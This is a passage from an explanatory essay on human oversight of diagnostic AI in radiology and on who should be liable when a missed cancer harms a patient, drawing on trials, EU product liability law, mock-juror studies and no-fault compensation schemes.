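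The result favours the main Italian argument over the French definition, because the warnings told doctors when to be careful, not how ChatGPT had reasoned. But the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, which gave other language models a good chance of noticing them. Real errors may be harder to spot, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake, and the traffic light would then be green despite the error. The trial also combined the accuracy figure with the traffic light, so it is unclear which helped.

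### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The councils most often recommend training. The Pakistani physicians had completed 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial included none, so we cannot tell from it whether the course helped. Still, a hospital cannot solve the problem just by sending its radiologists on a course. Courses could also go beyond general knowledge of AI. Sánchez suggests that doctors practise listing possible diagnoses themselves before they consult the software, though nobody has yet measured whether this improves their diagnoses.

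Improving the design of the software's output has better support. The German Ethics Council wants developers to build plausibility checks into systems, and the traffic light was roughly such a check. The French experiment suggests that clear labels on the software's marks also help. Taib and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold at which software marks a spot, because its failures to mark spots did more damage than its false alarms. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, which could lead to mistakes like the one in Version B.

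The most direct remedy is to have the doctor read the image before she sees the AI's answer, as German lung-cancer screening requires. In the British experiment, readers who had not yet seen the software's result found 71% of the cancers it missed. Doctors who read the image first would keep that advantage as long as they did not abandon a suspicion when the software gave the all-clear. Older detection programs for mammography often worked this way, and they helped a single reader find more cancers but led to too many recalls.

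ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), went further and had two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the image went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. The software could add a suspicion but could not lead a radiologist to dismiss one, so the error in Version A could not occur in the same way. However, two radiologists still had to read every mammogram, so a screening service that wants fully independent readers has to give up most of the saving in reading work that the MASAI trial achieved.

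Audits can test the AI or the doctors who use it. In an editorial on the British study, which Hall summarises, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. An update to the software or the X-ray machine can make the AI less accurate, and radiologists who are used to good results may not notice. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule periods when doctors work without the software.

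A hospital can easily count how often its doctors overrule the software. Sánchez suggests studying this rate but warns that it is ambiguous. A rate near zero may mean that the doctors approve whatever the software suggests, or that the software is excellent. The hospital can tell which only by finding out what happened to the patients. The French human guarantee colleges would do this, but no trial has yet shown that they, or any other form of audit, reduce the number of errors that reach patients.

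Protected reading time has the least evidence behind it, although the other conditions may depend on it. None of the experiments described here gave some doctors more time than others. The Pakistani trial does show that time alone is not enough, because its physicians had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case, generous for a busy clinic, and many still accepted the wrong advice. Screening radiologists have much less time per case. Researchers could randomly vary how many images each radiologist has to read in an hour and count the errors she catches. Until they do, a council that asks for protected time is relying on common sense, which is a reasonable basis for a cheap measure but a weak one in negotiations with a short-staffed hospital.

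### Can oversight make a faulty system look safe?

Some critics think that requiring human oversight does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from various countries, mostly about public administration, and argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, give governments a justification for using flawed algorithms, and shift blame for errors from those who chose the system to the employee who operates it.

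The argument also applies to medicine. Suppose a hospital would never buy software that left 100 errors in 1,000 results. The manufacturer replies that a doctor will review every result. The hospital assumes that she will work as well as she does unaided, so it expects 29 errors and agrees to buy the software. It gets 61 errors instead, so the promise of review has led it to buy a system that is less safe than it believed.

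According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals introduced the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians could ignore any alert, but each of them saw one patient at a time and could not tell how the model performed across thousands.

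Removing the doctors would not have improved the sepsis model. Even a reviewer who catches only 39 of every 100 errors spares 39 patients a mistake, as long as she does not overturn too many correct results. This defence of human oversight does not fully answer Green's point, because the better choice may have been not to use the software at all.

Green's own proposal is a better reply. He would keep human oversight but require an institution, before it uses an algorithm, to justify that use and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. In medicine, this would mean testing doctor and software together, as the German Medical Association has proposed, and not counting a doctor's review as a safeguard until someone has measured its effect.

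MASAI shows that such a test is feasible. Its radiologists were presumably as prone to automation bias as anyone else and must sometimes have trusted the software when it was wrong. But the trial's count of interval cancers included any harm from misplaced trust, and the AI procedure still passed. A Swedish programme that uses the same software in the same way can cite this evidence when it tells women that a radiologist checks the AI. A hospital with different software, fewer staff or a new procedure would need its own evidence.

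## Who should pay when a patient is harmed?

Even a hospital that tests its software and its radiologists together will miss some errors. If doctors find a woman's cancer a year late, she may need harsher treatment, lose income and have a worse chance of survival, and unless someone compensates her, she bears all of that herself. The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian councils want the hospital to pay first and then recover what it can from the manufacturer. European law makes parts of this advice easy to adopt and prevents any one country from adopting other parts alone.

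### What a patient must prove against a manufacturer

Since 1985, manufacturers in Europe have been liable for defective products even if they took every care, but lawyers disagreed about whether software sold without hardware counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, resolved this by defining software as a product. Its thirteenth recital treats AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

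The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added products launched on that day, which the original wording had left under neither the old law nor the new one. If the woman's hospital was already using its software when it read her mammogram in 2026, the 1985 rules will probably govern her claim, whenever she sues.

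Under the new directive, a patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A court will presume the defect in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
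- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the product is so complicated that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the court presumes it once the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

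A wrong all-clear is hardly an obvious malfunction, because it looks the same on screen as a right one. The woman in Version A, where the radiologist agreed with the software's wrong all-clear, would gain more from the rules on disclosure and complexity. Once she had presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she could ask for the manufacturer's test results on tumours like hers, and the court could order the company to present them in an understandable form. But the duty to disclose falls on the defendant, so if she sued only the manufacturer, she might need other rules to get the software's score from the hospital's archive.

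### Is a missed cancer a defect?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The councils think this definition suits diagnostic software poorly and want "lack of performance" to count as well. They do not discuss a provision that already partly does this. When courts judge a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

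A smoke alarm is an obvious example. The woman's lawyer could argue that screening software is another, since a hospital buys it so that cancers do not go untreated. The manufacturer would reply that the software only informs a radiologist, who prevents the damage. It would add that software that misses one cancer in ten may be among the best available, even though the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a smoke alarm. The court must also weigh other circumstances besides the failure, so the provision gives her an argument but does not guarantee that she wins.

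Two decisions of the EU's Court of Justice under the old directive suggest how such a dispute might go. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the court held that if a model of pacemaker or implanted defibrillator has a potential defect, every device of that model can count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. This should help patients harmed by software, because every hospital with the same version runs the same program. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The court held that wrong health advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A manufacturer might argue that a mistaken "clear" from its software is also wrong advice. That comparison seems weak, because the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the software itself generates the wrong result.

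Portugal, Spain and Italy cannot write the councils' wider definition into national law, because Article 3 of the directive forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules unless the directive provides otherwise. They would have to persuade the EU to amend the directive or wait for the Court of Justice to interpret it broadly.

They have much more freedom with hospitals. The directive does not affect national claims based on grounds other than a product defect. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress had burned a boy during an operation. The Court of Justice accepted a French rule that makes public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment they use, as long as patients can still claim against the manufacturer. So the joint opinion's main proposal on hospitals is legally possible, and France already has a version of it. At a French public hospital, the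 woman in Version A might win a claim against the hospital by proving that the software was defective, even if the radiologist had read the image properly.

The directive also partly settles how far a doctor's agreement with the software protects its manufacturer, which the joint opinion left open. Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else's act or omission helped cause the harm. It could not offer the woman half the money on the ground that the radiologist should have seen the lesion. The manufacturer may still try to recover part of the cost from the hospital under national law. A hospital or insurer that has compensated her can claim against the manufacturer in her place if national law or a contract transfers her rights to it.

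None of this helps the woman in Version B much. The software flagged her cancer, and the radiologist overrode the flag. She would have to argue that constant false alarms made the product unsafe, which is harder to do when the flag in her own case was right.

### The directive that Europe abandoned

Product liability does not cover a doctor or hospital that only uses the software. The AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2022 was partly meant to help patients with fault claims against them. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal included the presumption of causality on which the French councils had relied, and would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Patients would still have had to establish that somebody was at fault. If a hospital had ignored the software's instructions,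 for example, the presumption could have meant that the woman did not have to prove that this was why the software missed her tumour.

Writers give different dates for the end of the AI liability proposal because its withdrawal took eight months. The Commission announced its intention to withdraw it on 11 February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) traces the formal withdrawal to a Commission meeting on 16 July and a notice in the Official Journal on 6 October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American criticism of European AI rules may have influenced the decision, but considers that the proposal was already in trouble. In May 2025, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

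In 2020 Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, a group that could have included hospitals. The three councils have revived something close to that idea for medicine, after the EU dropped even a milder version. In practice, a patient will have new help in proving a case against a manufacturer, but only whatever her own country provides against a hospital.

### Doctors as crumple zones

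*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed when it fails, although she had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the technology.

Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Yet the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generators, and for weeks managers had tolerated a pipe that kept clogging, which set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to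 an account that leaves out the people who designed the displays and ran the plant.

A radiologist in Version A is in a similar position. She controls how she reads the image, but somebody else chose the threshold, the training data and the number of images on her list. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain why claims under English law still tend to fall on her. Proving that a doctor was careless is more routine than proving a defect in opaque software, which takes expensive experts. Her employer must also pay for her negligence and is sure to have the money. The doctor or hospital could then seek a contribution from the software company, but the purchase contract may exclude it.

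Whom the patient blames matters even when the employer pays, because the employer's liability rests on a finding that the doctor was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can damage a clinician professionally and personally even if it costs her nothing. The same article argues that the arrangement gives software companies little reason to improve a system beyond what makes it profitable. Europe's new directive should weaken the second criticism. England kept the old rules when it left the EU, so Lawton and colleagues' account will remain accurate there for longer.

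Not all doctors feel trapped. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists in Britain's National Health Service worried about liability before their hospital introduced a program for chest X-rays. Some were wary of overriding it at first but soon became comfortable doing so. One cancer-care professional in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* said that a wrong report is always the radiologist's error, which is an honourable view but also one that a company selling such software would like its customers to hold.

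### Does a named person take more care?

Defenders of the doctor's liability reply that a doctor who knows she will answer for a result checks the image more carefully, and that if everyone shares the blame, perhaps nobody will check it carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this argument on 96 Chinese physicians. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from a chatbot and could then revise the diagnosis. The researchers varied only what they told the physicians about responsibility.

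| What physicians were told | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing special (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician bears full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developer share it equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the situation, with a reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no difference. Sharing responsibility equally may have made diagnoses worse, although the drop could be due to chance. It clearly made physicians' confidence a poorer match for their accuracy. Only the reminders improved accuracy.

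The study had only 24 physicians in each group, and reading a statement on a screen is not like facing a lawsuit. The control group presumably already believed that doctors answer for their diagnoses, so the study cannot show what would happen if that belief disappeared. Still, it does not support the idea that giving doctors more responsibility makes them more accurate. It is also a warning to councils that favour distributed responsibility. A hospital can share the cost of an error with the manufacturer without telling its radiologists that someone else is responsible for half of each reading.

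The reminders appeared only when the doctor and the software disagreed, so they would have helped in Version B but not in Version A, where the two agreed.

### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, so researchers have asked the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the most relevant experiment in 2025, which AuntMinnie describes in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* In the experiment, 652 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had done and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist.

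| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too (as in Version A) | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it (as in Version B) | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who misses something that the software caught is therefore legally worse off than one who worked without software, as Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). If the software misses it too, the radiologist is about as well off as without software. At least where the software flags something, these results support the joint opinion's argument that a doctor who disagrees with an accurate system takes a legal risk that she avoids by agreeing.

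Hindsight probably contributes. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors struggle to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. In Version B, the software flagged the abnormality before anyone was harmed.

Showing participants the software's error rates helped the radiologist, more in the first case than in the second. In the invented screening group of 10,000 women, about 95% of flags are false alarms, nearly twice the rate participants saw, so a lawyer defending the radiologist in Version B would have a better figure to show. The error rate for all-clears deserves more suspicion, because only 60 of the 10,000 women have cancer. A useless program that cleared every woman would be wrong in only 0.6% of its all-clears, which is lower than the 1% that impressed participants. A court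 should also ask for the software's sensitivity.

The order of reading also affects how people judge a radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises a second experiment, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, with the flag already visible. Only 74 of 140 (53%) did so when she read it first without the AI and then again with it, although she had then missed the bleed twice. German lung-cancer screening already requires radiologists to read first without the AI and then with it. Researchers do not yet know whether this order would help a radiologist when the software also misses the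 lesion.

### Would European courts agree?

In Germany, judges rather than jurors decide malpractice cases, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore put one story to 248 German physicians as well as 1,358 German and 1,202 American adults. In the story, a doctor treats a woman for ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. The study repeats the design of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested 2,000 Americans.

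All three groups considered it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. German physicians rated accepting it 6.03 out of 7 on average and rejecting it 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it were rated about equally reasonable.

So the penalty for disagreement seems to extend beyond American juries. But 5.31 is still well above the middle of the scale, so German physicians on average thought the dissenting doctor had acted reasonably. They came from four university hospitals and may not judge as experienced court experts do. Choosing a dose also differs from reading a mammogram, where the radiologist has no guideline for what a particular image contains.

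*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital in Shenzhen, China, with a written rule harsher than the jurors' instinct. The hospital holds clinicians liable for any harm that results when they override a correct AI recommendation. Developers are liable for proven design flaws, and if both the AI and the clinician were wrong, a panel divides the liability. Under this rule, the radiologist in Version B would be liable, however good her reasons were.

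The public may blame hospitals more readily than the law holds them liable. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* reports that people held a hospital more responsible for harm, and were more inclined to complain or sue, when AI had been involved than when a doctor had acted alone. The reaction was milder if the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. The Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, takes this as a reason to keep doctors' oversight visible. It is a better reason to make that oversight effective, since a visible doctor who catches few errors would protect the hospital's reputation more than its patients.

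### What real courts have decided

Court judgments about a doctor's use of diagnostic AI are scarce, and Tacconelli and colleagues still described them as insufficient in September 2026. Lawsuits usually come years after a technology is introduced. In the county that includes Chicago, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT scans after eight years and the first over magnetic resonance imaging after four, according to figures in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

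*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examined 17 disputes in China about AI used to diagnose children and judged that liability had fallen on the wrong party in 11. Hospitals were sometimes held liable for faults in the algorithm, and developers for mistakes in its use. The article's percentages are unreliable because it first counts 12 of the disputes as misdiagnoses and later assigns a cause of misdiagnosis to all 17, but its examples still show that either party can be blamed for the other's errors.

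In September 2024, Pieces Technologies settled with the attorney general of Texas, who had accused it of exaggerating the accuracy of its software for summarising hospital records. This is the best-known American settlement over medical AI, and it involved no injured patient. Such an action can make a company correct its advertising, but it does not compensate a patient whose tumour was missed.

### New Zealand and the Nordic countries

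No-fault compensation would avoid most of these disputes, and several countries have used it for decades. They didn't design their schemes for AI, but when an AI system wrongly gives a patient the all-clear, it raises questions that these countries already resolve under the schemes for human error and faulty equipment.

New Zealand has had a public accident scheme since 1974. It covers residents and visitors, and since 2005 it has paid for "treatment injuries" regardless of whether a professional was at fault. It pays for treatment and rehabilitation, replaces up to 80% of lost earnings, and provides a lump sum for lasting impairment. In exchange, people give up the right to sue for ordinary damages over an injury the scheme covers.

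Sweden introduced patient insurance in 1975, and Finland, Norway and Denmark followed with their own schemes. Swedish care providers must carry the insurance, payments roughly follow the ordinary rules on damages, and patients may still go to court. Compensation depends mainly on whether the injury was avoidable. For a wrong diagnosis, Swedish assessors ask what an experienced specialist would have concluded. Patients injured by faulty medical equipment do not need to meet that test.

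Even these schemes do not pay for every missed cancer. New Zealand's law counts a "failure" to give treatment as an injury, and in *Adlam* (2017) its Court of Appeal held that a failure means falling short of an expected standard. This inquiry is milder than a negligence trial because no individual is accused, but someone still has to judge whether the reading met that standard.

| | Version A: AI clears, radiologist agrees | Version B: AI flags, radiologist overrides |
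|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Likely cover if the reading fell below the expected standard; possible cover if the software counts as failed equipment | Likely cover if the reading fell below the expected standard |
| Sweden | Payment if an experienced specialist would have seen the lesion, or if the software was faulty | Payment if an experienced specialist would have seen the lesion |

In both countries the woman would also have to show that the delay made her worse off, since neither scheme compensates her for the cancer itself. The two versions differ little, but a fund limited to injuries from AI might treat them very differently. This is a strong argument for building on general patient insurance instead of creating a special fund for AI, as the neutrality model would.

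#### Deterrence and learning

Critics fear that doctors and hospitals will take less care if no one sues them, but the limited evidence does not support the worst of these fears. A 2002 review of hospital records by Peter Davis and colleagues linked about 13% of New Zealand admissions to an adverse event. Similar reviews found about 17% in Australia and 11% in two London hospitals, where patients could sue. Definitions varied, so the figures show only that New Zealand was not an obvious outlier.

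These countries also keep discipline separate from payment. A New Zealand patient can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates doctors and hospitals whether or not the accident scheme has paid. Insurers can also learn from claims. Sweden's main patient insurer, which the regional health authorities own, has used its records of birth injuries to support a national programme for safer maternity care. A patient insurer that recorded which software version was used in each case of missed cancer could spot a repeated fault sooner than any single hospital. It would perform part of the role of a French human guarantee college, but with far more cases.

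Manufacturers are harder to deter. New Zealand's ban on lawsuits also protects them, so a company whose software keeps missing tumours there mainly risks action by regulators and the loss of customers. In Sweden, the patient insurer can reclaim money from a manufacturer under product liability law. The Swedish arrangement looks better for AI because the manufacturer is best able to fix the software everywhere at once.

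Charging manufacturers according to their errors would work in a similar way. In the invented group of 10,000 women, the software clears 6 who have cancer. If radiologists behaved like the readers in the British experiment, they would find about 4 of those cancers unaided but only about 2 after seeing the software's all-clear. A fund that paid €100,000 to each of the 2 women whose cancers were missed because of the all-clear would need €20 per mammogram, and a company that halved those misses could halve its contribution. The Product Liability Directive lets states use such funds, preferably financed without public money, to compensate victims of defective products who can't get compensation from anyone liable.

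### Manufacturers who accept liability, and their insurers

A few companies have volunteered to pay. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening software LumineticsCore, accepts liability for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic insures its prescription chatbot in Utah. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has asked all developers of autonomous medical AI to accept liability and carry malpractice insurance.

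The offer makes commercial sense, because few family doctors would install a device that diagnoses eye disease if they were liable for diagnoses based on images they cannot read. It usually covers only proper use of the product. If software alone had cleared the woman's mammogram and its manufacturer had made such a promise, she would know whom to claim from. But once a radiologist signs the report, the manufacturer can describe its product as mere support and say the radiologist is responsible. Lawton and colleagues add that the label "support" also makes a system cheaper and quicker to bring to market. A rule that a doctor must always decide can therefore relieve the manufacturer of liability, which the councils do not want.

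Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the experiment about reading order, told AJMC (2026) that he expects software companies to get better at shielding themselves from liability. In the EU, Article 15 of the directive will prevent them from using a contract to avoid liability to an injured patient. They could still seek such protection in a contract with a hospital, but a public buyer with many hospitals is in a far stronger position than a single clinic to refuse it.

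Insurers are covering some AI risks and excluding others. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than its maker promised, which suits a hospital that has lost money as a result. But standard wording available since January 2026 lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. These policies are separate from doctors' malpractice cover, but the exclusions show that insurers do not yet trust their own estimates of the risk. Compulsory insurance would fail if nobody sold it at an affordable price. By December 2030, the European Commission must report on how the Product Liability Directive is working, including whether companies can get insurance.

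### How the councils' proposals fare

The law and the experiments support some of the councils' proposals much better than others.

| Proposal | What supports it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital pays first | *Dutrueux* allows it for defective equipment; Swedish providers already insure patients | Whether hospitals would then press radiologists to obey the software |
| Doctors repay only after gross negligence or intent | Mock jurors punish doctors who wrongly reject a flag | Whether protected doctors disagree with software more often, and more wisely |
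| Inaccuracy counts as a product defect | The provision on products meant to prevent damage | How accurate a court will expect software to be |
| Insurance pays without proof of fault | Decades of practice in New Zealand and the Nordic countries | Premiums for AI, and their effect on manufacturers |
| Doctors answer for errors in reasoning that the software displays | Little: the juror experiments disclosed error rates, not reasons | Whether an explanation on the screen makes courts harsher |

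The Council of Europe suggests an indemnity for professionals who follow their training and the instructions. No trial has tested this idea either, but it fits the experiment on reading order, in which mock jurors viewed radiologists more favorably if they first read the image without the software. If the instructions specified that order, an indemnity would reward radiologists for following it.

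In the juror experiments, participants judged only the radiologist. Researchers could repeat the experiments with the hospital and the manufacturer as defendants too, and with judges or court experts instead of the public. This would cost little and show whether people still blame the radiologist when they can blame someone else. Criminal liability needs different research, because neither the new directive nor the experiments establish when it is a crime for a radiologist to trust an AI's "clear" result.
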